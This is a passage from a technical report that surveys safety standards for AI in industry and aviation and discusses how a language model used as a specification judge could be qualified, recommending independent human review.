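The existing guidance is a technical report, TR 5469, published by ISO/IEC as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. According to the table of contents published by Standards Australia, an annex analyses which of IEC 61508's software techniques apply to AI. TS 22440, still a draft, has a slightly wider scope. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part covers AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, and "verify" includes the use of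 a learned system as a judge. The draft also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, describes desired properties of data. Validas, which sells tool qualification services, suggests in *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* that engineers could turn these properties into a list of possible tool errors. For example, a labelling tool that lost all the night-time images would make the data unrepresentative. This approach is useful for tools that prepare training data, but not for models used as judges.

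Aviation's main document is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes it as guidelines for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning, with publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of the year as the target. EASA has also proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that the proposed rules leave generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension. In June, EASA (2026) announced a new issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present.

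| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closes on 13 November; The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 | Products and development tools |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | AI in products, and AI used as a development tool |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC | AI in products, and AI used as a development or verification tool |
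| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI in vehicles, with some bearing on the tools that build it |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December | Products |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Mainly products |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed; comments closed on 12 August | Mainly products |

TS 22440 is thus the most likely source of rules for a learned judge. In aviation, EASA has stated that an unverified AI tool needs qualification, but the statement includes no method for qualifying one.

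### A judge for the shuttle's specification

Suppose the operator lets a language model decide whether the Lean statement matches the braking requirement, with no human reader. The model would get the same grades as a proof checker under all three standards. In aviation, the grade would be TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the model's approval were used to justify dropping other checks on a Level A controller.

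TQL-5 is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it does not require the developer's records. The operator could write a statistical requirement, such as "The judge shall flag at least 85 per cent of the unfaithful statements in a defined population", and test the tool against it. Whether an authority should grant credit for such a tool depends on how well it performs compared with the human review it replaces. Human readers make mistakes too, and ANSSI's Coq guide prints an example with its inequalities reversed. If careful readers also missed one unfaithful statement in eight, it would be hard to justify refusing the model the same credit. *ProofPatch* does not report a miss rate for human readers, so an operator would have to measure it on its own requirements.

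TQL-4 is much harder because the developer would have to specify every function of the language model, which nobody knows how to do.

For a single braking requirement, the operator gains little by replacing the human reader with a language model, because the statement may be only a few lines long. It is better for the model to raise objections and for a person to give approval. The model then needs no qualification, provided that the person actually reads the statement. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns of over-reliance on language models in safety engineering, and EASA says that just having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The reader should therefore record a verdict before seeing the model's.
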